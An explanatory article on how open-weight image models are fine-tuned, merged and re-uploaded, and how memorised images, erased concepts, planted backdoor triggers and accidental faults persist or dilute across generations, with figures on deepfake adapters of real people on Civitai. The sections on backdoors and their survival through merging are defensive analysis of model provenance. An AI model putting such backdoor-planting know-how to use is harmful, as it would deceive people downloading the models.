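# Repeated fine-tuning of open-weight image models and the hidden behaviour it passes on

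## What is an open-weight image model, and how do other people change it?

An open-weight image model is a program that makes pictures from written descriptions and has weights that anyone can download. The weights are the numbers set during training, and the smaller models have about a billion of them. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, is the best-known family, and FLUX, from Black Forest Labs, is a later one. With DALL-E and Midjourney, the well-known commercial systems of 2022, customers sent a prompt to the company's servers and got a picture back, but never had a copy of the model.

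Anyone who has the weights can change them, and this is far cheaper than producing them. Training the first Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of processor time and cost about $600,000, but training the finished model to produce a new face or drawing style can take minutes. So most people start from a base model (one trained from scratch on a large image collection), adapt it, and publish a new checkpoint, which is a file holding all the weights of a model at one moment. Other people download that checkpoint and adapt it again. The model they started from is an ancestor of theirs, and theirs is its descendant, though the makers of the two may never have been in contact. Many such descendants are now in circulation, and they can have abilities and faults that their makers didn't add and can't easily see.

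### From prompt to picture

Most open image models follow the latent diffusion design, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed to reduce the computation needed for training. The design's three working parts are a text encoder, a denoiser and an image decoder.

Suppose a user types "a cat in a top hat". The text encoder turns the words into a list of vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses an existing encoder, CLIP, which was originally trained to match captions to pictures. The software then fills a small grid with random numbers. This grid is the latent, a compressed stand-in for a picture. In SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion released in 2023, the latent measures 128 by 128 positions for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

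The denoiser receives the grid, the text vectors and a number for the current noise level, and estimates the noise in the grid. The software subtracts some of that estimate and runs the denoiser again, often a few dozen times. The text guides every step through cross-attention layers, in which each position of the grid draws on the text vectors most relevant to it. The image decoder then turns the cleaned-up grid into pixels in a single pass.

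The denoiser is by far the largest of the three parts. It has 860 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.6 billion in SDXL, whose two text encoders add another 817 million (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). The image decoder is one half of an autoencoder; the other half, the encoder, compresses pictures into latents. Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder first and separately, and saw it as an advantage that many later models could reuse it. People who talk about fine-tuning Stable Diffusion nearly always mean changing the denoiser, sometimes along with the text encoder.

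Training works on the same parts in the other direction. The developer takes a captioned picture, compresses it into a latent z, picks a noise level t at random, and mixes in random noise ε to get a noisy latent zₜ. The denoiser then has to estimate the noise. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the average squared error of that estimate:

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

Here ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate, c is the encoded caption, and E is the average over pictures, noise levels and noise samples. After each batch of pictures, the training software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L.

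Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a transformer as the denoiser, where older models used a convolutional U-Net. They are trained with rectified flow, which mixes picture and noise along a straight line, zₜ = (1 − t)z + tε. *ConceptAttention* (2025) shows that their training objective can still be written as a squared error on the noise, with a weight that depends on t, so the account above approximately holds for them too.

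This loss is an average over the pictures and captions in the training set. It doesn't measure what the model draws for prompts unlike any in that set, so a low loss doesn't rule out hidden behaviour in response to them.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means loading an existing model's weights and continuing to train them, with the same loss, on a new and usually much smaller set of captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion's developers, for example, made version 1.2 by fine-tuning version 1.1 on pictures selected for their looks.

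Full fine-tuning can change every weight of the denoiser. It produces a new checkpoint with as many weights as its parent. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, call this the method's major downside, because every new task needs its own full-size copy. Subtracting the parent's weights from the new ones gives the weight difference, which some papers call a task vector.

Fine-tuning can work with very few images. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on three to five photographs of a single subject, such as a particular dog. They gave every photograph the same caption, "a V dog", where V stands for a rare string of letters. Training took about 1,000 steps, or five minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor. Afterwards, prompts containing the rare string produced images of that dog in any setting the user described. They got the best likeness when they trained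 all the layers.

### LoRA adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to go on top of them. Hu and colleagues devised it for language models. A neural network consists largely of big matrices, and for each matrix W that they wanted to adapt they learned two thin ones, B and A, whose product is the correction:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, which the user sets low. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. The method relies on the assumption that the change a new task requires is much simpler than the matrix it applies to. On the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. That result is for text, and a drawing style may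 not be equally simple.

A 1,280 by 1,280 matrix has 1,638,400 weights. A rank-8 adapter for it consists of two smaller matrices, B (1,280 by 8) and A (8 by 1,280), with 10,240 numbers each. Together they have 20,480 numbers, or 1.25% as many as the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general rule as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. Multiplying B by A produces a full 1,280 by 1,280 matrix, so the adapter can change all 1.6 million weights, though its low rank restricts the pattern of those changes.

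In image models, adapters are usually attached to the denoiser's attention layers. *LoRA*, a training guide from Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts many of these models, attaches one to each of the four matrices in those layers (query, key, value and output), and optionally to the text encoder. Its example run, on captioned pictures from the cartoon *Naruto*, takes about five hours on a gaming card with 11 GB of memory. An adapter file is a few hundred megabytes at most. Adapters are also used with newer models than the ones they first spread with, and Hugging Face supports them for FLUX.2, Qwen-Image, Z-Image and ERNIE-Image.

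### Beside the checkpoint or folded into it

A user can apply an adapter in two ways, and the choice affects what the next person can find out.

The first option is to keep the adapter as a separate file and load it alongside the checkpoint. The software then multiplies the adapter's correction by a scale the user controls and adds it at run time. At 0 the model behaves like the unmodified parent, and at 1 the adapter has its full effect. Users can see that an adapter is present, switch it off and compare the pictures.

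The second way is to do the addition once and store the sum. Hugging Face's guide to loading adapters, also titled *LoRA*, gives an example with two adapters for SDXL, one for the look of furniture assembly instructions and one for the style of the artist Feng Zikai. The user loads them at strengths of 0.7 and 0.8, fuses both into the model, unloads the adapter files and saves the result, which then loads like any other model. The software can undo the fusing of a single adapter while that adapter is still loaded. It cannot do this when several are fused at once, so the guide tells users to reload the original model.

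The folded checkpoint has the same set of matrices as its parent, in the same sizes. You can't separate W from BA by looking at their sum, just as you can't tell whether 12 came from 7 + 5 or 9 + 3. Hu and colleagues recover the original by subtracting BA, but a stranger who downloads the folded file has no copy of BA to subtract. Unless the publisher mentions the adapter in the description, the stranger has no reason to suspect there was one.

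### Merging

Merging makes a new checkpoint from existing ones by arithmetic, with no training and no pictures. In its plainest form it is a weighted average, taken weight by weight:

M = λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂ + … + λₙWₙ, where the λ's add up to 1

The models must have the same architecture so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the others. If they also share a base model, the same formula amounts to taking the base model's weights and adding a weighted sum of each model's differences from them. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026) writes the formula this way for language models.

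The usual explanation for why the average of two working networks also works is that both started from the same pretrained weights. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) write that models fine-tuned from the same weights often lie in a single basin, a region of weight settings where error is low throughout, so points between two good models tend to be good as well. They fine-tuned CLIP 72 times with different training settings to recognise the objects in photographs. The plain average of all 72 models scored 79.97% on ImageNet, a standard test, slightly below the best single model at 80.38%. When they added a model to the average only if accuracy on held-out pictures did not fall, the result scored 81.03%. These models label pictures, however, and *Ensembling Diffusion Models via Adaptive Feature Aggregation* (2024) notes that merging had received little study for models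 that generate them.

*ScoreFusion* (2024) describes merging as a common way of adapting models in the online Stable Diffusion community, where a popular interface has a page for it. Hobbyists usually merge the denoiser, setting either one ratio for all of it or a separate ratio for each block of layers. A tool called autoMBW tries out combinations and keeps the one whose pictures score highest on an automatic measure of beauty. Because this search selects only for looks, the winning merge could carry any rare behaviour that the test prompts didn't bring out.

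Merging also works on adapters. If two adapters belong to the same base, averaging their corrections and adding the result to the base gives the same model as averaging the two complete checkpoints, as *ScoreFusion* notes. Professional developers also average checkpoints. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports averaging several from late in one training run to reduce the random variation from individual steps. This is a much milder change than merging models made by strangers, because the checkpoints all come from the same team and the same run.

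### Four kinds of hidden behaviour

Hidden behaviour is anything a model can do, or does under certain conditions, that neither its description nor ordinary use reveals. Sorting it by origin is useful.

Some hidden behaviour comes from the training data. If one photograph appears there many times, a prompt close to its caption may produce a near copy. Nobody intended this, and a user who never types anything like the caption will not see it.

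Some hidden behaviour is behaviour that a developer has suppressed but not removed. For example, a developer might use a technique called concept erasure to edit a model so that a living painter's name no longer produces the painter's style. The name now produces a generic landscape, but the weights that produced the style may be largely intact, with only the link from the name to the style blocked.

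Other behaviour is planted deliberately. With a backdoor, an odd word in the prompt makes the model draw, for instance, a certain company's logo, while all other prompts work normally. The mechanism is similar to that of DreamBooth, for which Ruiz and colleagues looked for rare strings because neither the text encoder nor the denoiser had strong associations with them. Users are also unlikely to type such a rare word by chance. Adapters with harmless trigger words are common, and their makers give the word in the description, but the maker of a backdoor leaves it out. Planted signals can also be legitimate, such as a watermark in the weights that lets developers recognise copies of their model.

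The fourth kind is the accidental fault. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 sometimes drew a cat with the top of its head cut off. Podell and colleagues explain that all the pictures in a training batch must be the same size, so the software cropped them at random, and the models learned to draw cropped pictures. For SDXL, they supplied the crop position as an extra input during training and set it to zero when generating. SDXL still produces cropped pictures when a user sets that input to another value.

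Ruiz and colleagues observed a side effect that fits the definition of hidden behaviour better than cut-off heads, which anyone who makes enough pictures will come across. When they fine-tuned a model on one dog, it slowly lost the ability to draw other dogs, which they call language drift. They countered this by also training the model on pictures of ordinary dogs that it had made before fine-tuning. A hobbyist who skips that step and only asks for the one dog may publish the damaged model without noticing.

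These kinds overlap. For example, someone who slips doctored pictures into a public image collection plants a behaviour through the training data.

All four concern what the weights compute, but a downloaded model file can also contain malicious code. Many older checkpoints use Python's pickle format, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page warns that merely loading such a file can run any commands an attacker has put in it. The safetensors format prevents this. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, a file in this format holds a short header and raw numbers, with nothing executable. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside security review found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code. The format makes only the loading safe, so a backdoored model saved as safetensors still has its backdoor.

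## How are image models copied, adapted and recorded?

A weights file need not record how the model was made, so someone who downloads one may have to rely on what the uploader put on its web page. The two main sites for image models are Hugging Face and Civitai. Hugging Face hosts models of every kind, including language models and speech recognisers. Civitai, which opened in 2022, concentrates on image generation, and its members also post pictures, comment on each other's models and pay for new ones.

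A model's page on Hugging Face normally has a free-text description, called a model card, and metadata fields for details such as the licence, task and language. The "base_model" field holds the name of the parent model. A tag marks the new model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy (one that stores the weights with fewer digits to save space). The uploader or their training software fills in these fields, and any of them can be empty.

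### Family trees on Hugging Face

Researchers can draw family trees of models by following the base_model field from child to parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) does this for a snapshot of the whole site, which then held 1.86 million models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports over 1.5 million models on the site, with more than 100,000 added each month, and maps about 63,000 of the documented ones in detail.

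Laufer and colleagues found that the image model FLUX.1-dev has more direct children than any other model on the site, even though text generation is the most common task there. Its tree is large but simple. Among about 314,000 models, Horwitz and colleagues found that over 96% of vision models were one step away from the base model at the root of their tree. Only 55% of language models were that close, and over 5% were at least five steps away. Some chains on the site are nearly 40 generations long, but given these figures, they are probably chains of language models.

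Adapters help explain why the image trees are so flat. About half of the models made from Stable Diffusion 1.4 were adapters. The share grew with each later version, and people who adapt FLUX now overwhelmingly make adapters. Adapters usually have no descendants, and Laufer and colleagues found them far less likely to have any than fine-tuned checkpoints. So thousands of people can build on FLUX without building on each other's work. They may still load several of each other's adapters at once to make a picture, but the tree doesn't record combinations that exist only on somebody's computer.

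The family trees are too incomplete to show how often a fault that one hobbyist added to an image model gets into other people's models. They record hardly anyone starting from a hobbyist's model, but fewer than 30% of models name a parent, and those that do may name the wrong generation. For example, Gerchegg repackaged a checkpoint from a user called chapel as *Hyphoria Qwen v1 Diffusers* and credited the original in the text of the card. The site's family tree for that page shows only Qwen-Image, the base model from which chapel's checkpoint derives, so anyone who counts generations from the tree will place the repackaged model one step too close to the root.

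If people often name the famous base model and leave out the lesser-known checkpoint between it and their own model, the real family trees are deeper than the recorded ones. The declared links alone don't show how much deeper, but some researchers try to infer the missing links from the models' weights.

The figures on merging may also be misleading. Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models, and suggest that people working on vision have underused it. For image generators, this is hard to reconcile with *ScoreFusion*, which describes merging as common among Stable Diffusion hobbyists. Differences in record-keeping could explain much of the gap. Horwitz and colleagues note that many merges come from a few popular software libraries, which typically list the parent models in the model card. If people use those libraries mostly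 to merge language models, and hobbyists merge image models with tools that record nothing, the recorded rates would differ widely even if merging were equally common for both kinds of model.

Both studies date from 2025, and people have since moved on to newer base models. fal's *Krea 2 Style LoRAs* indexes 1,503 style adapters for Krea 2, each with its own page on Hugging Face. One person chose all the styles, and some of the adapters were trained on only about five pictures. Rankings of base models by number of derived models are therefore unreliable as a measure of how many people use each one, because a single uploader can add 1,503 entries. FLUX.1-dev's first place in 2025 does show that it was very widely adapted.

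Laufer and colleagues also compared the text of models' metadata and model cards. Models from the same family tree had more similar text than models picked at random, and two children of the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than either was to the parent. Siblings may resemble each other because their makers used the same training software, which wrote the same tags. The comparison did not test whether models inherit behaviour, such as whether siblings draw the same memorised photograph.

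### What people add on Civitai

Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites an earlier count of over 100,000 fine-tuned variants of Stable Diffusion on the site.

Many of the site's models are made to draw particular real people. Hawkins and colleagues collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024. The 34,439 models had 14.9 million downloads in total, and 80% were LoRA adapters. They came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975 models, while about half had uploaded only one. Some of the people depicted were not well known, and at least one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Uploaders often reported training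 on as few as 20 pictures, and according to a video tutorial, it took 15 minutes to get results on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

The tag covers only models whose makers chose to apply it, so the same researchers also went through 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX variants by hand. They left out models that few people download and judged the rest by name and description. The share made to depict real people depended heavily on the site and the base model:

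| Base model family | Hugging Face | Civitai (LoRA adapters only) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| FLUX | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

About 96% of these models depicted women. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate pictures with any of them. They counted models by what the makers advertised, so their numbers would exclude a model that can draw a real person but has an innocent name.

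Merging an adapter into a checkpoint can produce a model whose page doesn't mention what the adapter does. For example, the page for an adapter that draws a particular actress usually names her, but the page for a general-purpose checkpoint that contains the adapter may not.

Civitai also runs a commission market called Bounties, where members describe what they want and offer a reward in the site's own currency, which costs one dollar per thousand units. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these requests, from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 2,984 (62%) were for LoRA adapters, which buyers could reuse and pass on, and another 1,475 were for finished pictures. The average reward was about five or six dollars.

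Adult content made up 48% of the requests, and more than half of the weekly total by September 2024. Ghosh and colleagues applied this label broadly, to any request with at least one example picture that had Civitai's "R" rating or higher, and an R can mean partial nudity or graphic violence. When they ran the example pictures through OpenAI's moderation tool instead, it flagged about 31% of the requests that had any. Only 323 requests were for images of identifiable real people, 289 of them women. Civitai banned such requests in August 2024, though some continued to appear, and it extended its stricter policy to the whole site in May 2025. All the celebrity counts given earlier predate that extension.

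### Copies, re-uploads and deletions

People also re-upload popular base models unchanged, and Horwitz and colleagues found many such duplicates on Hugging Face. These duplicates make ancestry harder to trace, because a model derived from the original is equally close to every copy.

Models also move between sites. John6666, a Hugging Face user, re-uploaded an anime model that the user waikitty had published on Civitai. The new page links to the original and credits waikitty. One of its tags refers to a merge, but its metadata list only one parent, NoobAI-XL 1.1. Another Hugging Face model card contains only a link to Civitai and some sample pictures. People downloaded that model 116 times in one month. If the Civitai page disappeared, they would have no description of the model. Arc en Ciel, another site that hosts image models, lets users import models from Civitai, export models to it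 and synchronise with it.

Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 models on Hugging Face that others had named as a source, and 1,612 of these, nearly 5%, no longer existed. The best-known case is Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its original page, at an address belonging to the company Runway, was deleted, which left 3,038 broken references. The model was still easy to get from other pages, and Hawkins and colleagues recorded over 3 million downloads of it a month. Horwitz and colleagues could repair the gap in their map by hand because Stable Diffusion 1.5 is so well known. The same repair is much harder for an obscure model, such as a hobbyist's merge that three people built on.

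Creators sometimes delete old versions of a model as routine housekeeping. *Ars Divina 7.2.4.a 0.2a* is a revamp of an anime merge first released on 31 December 2024, and its creator removed the earlier versions from Civitai. The new version uses a different recipe, including a different secondary base model, so its page is a poor guide to what the old versions contained. Any model already made by merging an old version now has an ancestor with no page.

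### Model cards and licences

The two big studies disagree about how many models have any documentation. Laufer and colleagues found model cards for 67% of models. Horwitz and colleagues write in one place that over half of all models have no card, and in another that over 60% have none, citing earlier papers for the higher figure. Both studies cover the same site at about the same time, so these figures can't all be right. Laufer and colleagues' figure is easier to trust because they requested every card individually and obtained the text of 1,247,149 of them. But they counted any text as a card, even one of 11 characters, so a count of useful cards would be lower.

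Researchers disagree less about how little information model cards contain. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 15% of models report any measure of accuracy. Laufer and colleagues found that the typical card has about 240 words, and that a child model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. Nearly every model with a recorded relative has a card. About 30% of derived models have a card that includes the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

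The length of a model card is a crude measure, however. A company's card for a base model may include pages of test results and citations that a hobbyist's adapter doesn't need. Automatically generated text can also be more reliable than a person's memory, as with merging libraries that record the parent models. Someone worried about inherited behaviour needs to know the parent model, the training images and the method, which fit in a few lines.

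Licences also change as models are adapted. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between a parent model and a child model, and found that the child had a different licence in 15% of them. When they arranged the twenty most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Licences that restrict what people may do with a model, including the two OpenRAIL licences that cover many Stable Diffusion models, mostly came before licences without such restrictions, such as MIT and Apache 2.0.

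This is odd, because a restrictive licence often requires anyone who passes on a modified model to pass on the restrictions too. Google's Gemma licence explicitly requires this, yet when models made from Gemma changed licence, it was most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT. Laufer and colleagues suggest that uploaders' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Carelessness would produce a similar pattern if uploaders pick a familiar licence from a menu without checking the parent model's. In either case, a user several steps down the line may see a permissive licence on a model whose ancestor came with conditions, and may not realise that this raises a legal question.

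### Merges whose makers lost track

In 2022 the weights of a commercial anime model leaked onto the internet from NovelAI, a company that sells access to writing and image models, and hobbyists soon began merging it with others. On the discussion page of one such hobbyist's model, a user asked whether the base was the leaked model or a merge containing it, to avoid fine-tuning on top of it by accident. The hobbyist replied that it was not the base, but that it could have come in through one of the models merged in later. The hobbyist couldn't confirm this because they had forgotten which models those were, and they were unwilling to remake the model at once because that would be expensive.

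The person asking was right to check before building on the model, and they asked the only person who could have known the answer. No record of it remained, except perhaps in the weights.

Other model authors have also admitted to gaps in their records. One anime model's card gives the starting point as a version of Anything V3, a popular merge, with "most of the NAI removed from it". It then lists six further merges in order, but the author has put only a question mark for two of them. The card ends with an apology for not keeping proper track.

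NovelAI later published the weights of its oldest anime model itself, for research and personal use. The model is based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and is covered by two licences, one of which forbids commercial use. Anyone who suspects that a merged model contains it can now compare that model with an official copy, although a match would be harder to detect after several rounds of averaging.

Some merging methods produce no record of which parts came from which model, so even the author may not know. For example, the author of Hyphoria, a merge for illustration, started from Illustrious XL 2.0 and lists fourteen source models in all. One is an unreleased merge, so nobody else can examine it, and several of the others are themselves merges. The author's script compared the denoisers and text encoders of all the models and picked the version of each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix)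 that it rated best, rather than averaging them. The author could make the script more likely to pick from some models, but didn't make the final selections, and writes that they can't say what part of which model ended up where.

The author also warned of odd fringes at the sides of the pictures. A lineage record should help with accidental faults like this. If the author knew which layers came from which model, they could replace the ones most likely to be causing the fault and try again. Without that knowledge, any of the fourteen source models could be responsible, or none of them, since layers that work well in their own models may work badly together. The author copied the merge's list of licences from the page of Plant Milk, one of the source models.

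Ordinary averaging is much easier to write down. *SweetTooth V1 (merge)*, which a user called Mythspire published, has a complete recipe for its denoiser. It is 70% of one intermediate merge and 30% of another. The first intermediate is 60% CopyCat and 40% One Obsession, and the second is 60% WAI-illustrious and 40% SweetPoison. Multiplying through gives the share of each source in the final average:

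- CopyCat: 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%
- One Obsession: 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%
- WAI-illustrious: 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%
- SweetPoison: 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%

The text encoder and the image decoder come from CopyCat unchanged. The card also gives a checksum, a number computed from the file that lets downloaders confirm they have the same file. But all of this information is in free text. Hugging Face shows a warning at the top of the page that the card's metadata are empty or missing, so a researcher who follows the base_model field would find no parents listed. The recipe also omits the ancestry of the four named sources. If SweetPoison is itself a merge, its ancestors each contribute some part of the 12%, and finding them depends on how carefully its author recorded them.

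A recipe can also leave out important details. In the notes for *Ars Divina 7.2.4.a 0.2a*, the author mentions having "baked a couple of LoRAs" into the checkpoint to clean up noise along fine lines, but doesn't name these adapters or give their strengths. The adapters may well be harmless, but a reader who wanted to test the merge for their trigger words or anything else they had learned wouldn't know what to look for.

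Good records are possible without much effort. In August 2026, oron1208 published *OOO_ANIMA-29B-V10*, an anime model. Its card names Anima-2.9B as the parent and traces that model to Cosmos-Predict2, a base model from the chip maker NVIDIA. It credits CircleStone Labs for the original Anima and keeps that company's non-commercial licence. The card also gives the training software, the resolution, and the trigger tag that brings out the intended style. There is a separate version for further training, so people needn't start from the one tuned for everyday use.

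The model's documentation is weakest on training data. The author used about 600,000 pictures and describes how the captions work, but doesn't identify the collection. Someone who builds on this model can find out which models it came from, but can't check the pictures for duplicates, private photographs or doctored images.

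## How do successive changes add up in the weights?

Even if the makers of a checkpoint kept no record, its weights are still the exact sum of everything they did. Let W₀ be the weights of the base model, and W₁, W₂ and so on the checkpoints that people made from it in turn. Each step has a weight difference, Δₖ = Wₖ − Wₖ₋₁, and adding all the differences to the base gives the latest model:

Wₙ = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

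This holds for every kind of step. In full fine-tuning, Δ is the change training made to the weights. For a fused LoRA adapter, Δ is BA times the chosen strength. If someone merges a checkpoint W equally with another checkpoint V, Δ is ½(V − W). Anyone who has the base model can subtract it from the latest checkpoint to get the total change, but they can't split the total into steps without the checkpoints in between.

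The steps are less independent than the formula suggests. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the current model's errors, so Δ₂ depends on W₁ as well as on the new pictures. Suppose a model has a single weight and fits the new pictures best when that weight is 2. Training changes the weight by +1 if it starts at 1, but by −1 if it starts at 3. Adding the +1 change to the model that starts at 3 would move its weight to 4, further from the best value.

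People move differences between models in this way. *allow baking in VAE in checkpoint merger tab*, a change by AUTOMATIC to the code of a popular Stable Diffusion interface, gives the formula for an "add difference" merge as A + (B − C) × M. The merge takes what B learned since its parent C and adds it to A at strength M. Loading a LoRA adapter onto a checkpoint other than the one it was trained on has the same effect. Both methods work best when the model the change was learned on and the model it is added to are close in the weights that matter for the task. By default, the interface includes the recipe in the merged file's name, for example "0.7(A) + 0.3(B)", but it leaves the recipe out if the user types a custom name.

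### Directions that training leaves alone

A model with two weights is enough to show how a hidden behaviour can outlast fine-tuning. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the strength of an ordinary request in the prompt and x₂ is the strength of a rare word. The ancestor has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, so the rare word alone, at strength 1, produces an output of 3.

Someone now fine-tunes this model on examples that never contain the rare word, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a target of 2. The loss L is the squared error, and its gradient has two parts:

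∂L/∂w₁ = 2 × error × x₁

∂L/∂w₂ = 2 × error × x₂

Since x₂ is zero in every example, the second part is always zero. Training moves w₁ from 1 to 2 and leaves w₂ at 3, however long it runs. The new owner's model does what they wanted, but the rare word still produces 3.

In a network with a billion weights, too, plain gradient descent never moves the weights along a direction in which the gradient is always zero. Training in practice departs slightly from this. Many people use weight decay, which shrinks every trained weight a little at each step whether or not the data involve it. Common optimisers such as AdamW also scale the step for each weight separately, which can alter a combination of weights that plain gradient descent would leave unchanged.

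Real prompts also overlap. Suppose the text encoder represents the ordinary captions and the rare word slightly alike, so that the new examples have x₂ = 0.1 instead of 0. Training to the same target of 2 then ends at about w₁ = 1.69 and w₂ = 3.07, and the response to the rare word becomes slightly stronger. With a target of 1, training ends at about w₁ = 0.70 and w₂ = 2.97, and the response becomes slightly weaker. Whether the response strengthens or weakens depends on the new data, and the person training the model doesn't see the change in either case.

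A small overlap can eventually remove the behaviour altogether. If some of the new examples have x₂ = 0 and others have x₂ = 0.1, and the target is always 2, the only perfect fit is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0. Training will reach that fit, but it corrects the last part of the error about 400 times more slowly than the main part. A hobbyist who stops when the pictures look right will stop long before then. Similar reasoning suggests how an erased concept might return if later training happens to undo part of the erasure.

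### Dilution by merging

Averaging works differently, because it shrinks an ancestor's weight difference whether or not any data involve it. Take a model W₀ + Δ and merge it equally with an unrelated model W₀ + E made from the same base. The result is W₀ + ½Δ + ½E. Each further equal merge with an unrelated model halves what is left of Δ:

| Equal merges | Share of Δ remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
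| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 6.25% |

The calculation assumes that none of the other models contains any of Δ. That is doubtful among hobbyists, who keep reusing the same popular checkpoints. If the fourth partner contained all of Δ, the final share would be half of 12.5% plus half of 100%, or 56.25%. An "add difference" merge adds to A without first scaling it down, so 100% of A's own difference remains after four such merges.

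A behaviour need not shrink in proportion to its weight difference, because the network is nonlinear. Many of its units do nothing until their input passes a threshold. Suppose a unit switches on above 1, a trigger word gives it an input of 20 in the original model, and each equal merge halves that input. After four merges the input is 1.25, and the unit still switches on. An initial input of 6 would fall to 0.75 after three merges, and the unit would stay off. The partner models can also shift the threshold or the input, so researchers have to measure how well real backdoors survive merging.

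Horwitz and colleagues propose using a map of model ancestry to warn people when a model descends from one with a known bias. Such a warning is a good reason to test the descendant, but the ancestor's share of the weights doesn't show how strong the bias will be or whether any of it remains.

### A broken list of word positions

Merging can also damage parts of a checkpoint that were never trained. The CLIP text encoder takes up to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds a vector to each one to mark its position in the prompt. Older Stable Diffusion checkpoints store these positions as a list of numbers, which should run from 0 to 76.

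The documentation of *sd-webui-model-converter*, a checkpoint converter, warns that merging sometimes corrupts this list, and gives the popular merge Anything V3 as an example. The likely cause is rounding. A merging program that averages the list along with the weights might calculate 0.7 × 41 + 0.3 × 41 and get 40.99999. If other software then drops the fraction, position 41 becomes 40, and two tokens get the same place vector. The documentation adds that saving a faulty model at half precision can repair the list by accident. This fits the rounding explanation, because half precision can't represent 40.99999 and rounds it to 41.

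Other published merges had the same problem. In *simply fix clip position ID*, AnaNoSleep offered repaired copies of three versions of a merge called CopperMix. The code AUTOMATIC published lists only one entry to skip when merging, the position list. According to a documentation page marked as AI-generated, ComfyUI, another image-generation program, also leaves out position numbers when it merges text encoders.

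Skipping the list during a merge prevents new errors but leaves existing ones in place. AUTOMATIC's tool keeps model A's list, so if A is a faulty copy of Anything V3, the merged model is faulty too. Fine-tuning doesn't repair the list either, because training doesn't adjust the position numbers. The fault can therefore pass through any number of merges and fine-tuning runs until someone resets the list or uses software that ignores the stored copy.

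This fault is unusually easy to check for, since the correct list is the same for every model with this encoder. The converter has an option to keep the wrong numbers, because fixing them changes the model's behaviour and some users prefer the model as it was.

### What five photographs change

In *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) tested how much ordinary fine-tuning affects things it was not meant to change. They taught Stable Diffusion ten subjects, including a lamp, a cat, a lighthouse and two people, one at a time from about five photographs. They did this once with DreamBooth and once with Custom Diffusion, which trains only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. Each model started from the unmodified base, so the experiment covers only one round of fine-tuning.

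They first gave the models 10,000 prompts written by real users, most of them unrelated to the ten subjects, and compared the pictures with those the base model made from the same random noise. Almost every prompt gave a somewhat different picture, and a minority gave pictures that no longer matched the prompt. The small differences are weak evidence of harm, since almost any change to the weights alters pictures slightly.

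Their second test is more informative. A diffusion model can label photographs: the software adds noise to a photograph, asks the denoiser to estimate the noise under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest error. If fine-tuning has damaged what the model knows about cats, it will label cats less accurately. The results, in percent correct and averaged over the ten subjects, were as follows:

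| Test photographs | Base model | After DreamBooth | After Custom Diffusion | Largest fall for one class, DreamBooth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) | 81.60 | 75.92 | 79.98 | 32.40 |
| STL10 (animals and vehicles) | 93.00 | 91.30 | 91.40 | 18.60 |
| Flowers | 50.00 | 46.61 | 47.65 | 64.00 |
| Pets | 86.87 | 82.61 | 83.46 | 36.43 |
| ObjectNet (everyday objects) | 28.50 | 25.26 | 25.75 | 56.00 |
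| Food | 71.09 | 65.48 | 65.25 | 56.00 |
| Aircraft | 23.40 | 19.36 | 19.44 | 58.00 |

The averages fell by only a few points, but some classes fell much further. One model mistook vacuum cleaners for microwaves, drills or laptops. The last column shows the worst class in each set, so it overstates the typical damage, and a few classes improved. Still, someone who had taught the model to draw their lamp might not notice the damage, because they would have no reason to test it on vacuum cleaners.

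Pictures of things closely related to the new subject changed more than pictures of distant ones, as the overlap example would suggest. Some of the changes to the distant ones came from the setting of the training photographs, whose background colour affected the colours of pictures of unrelated things.

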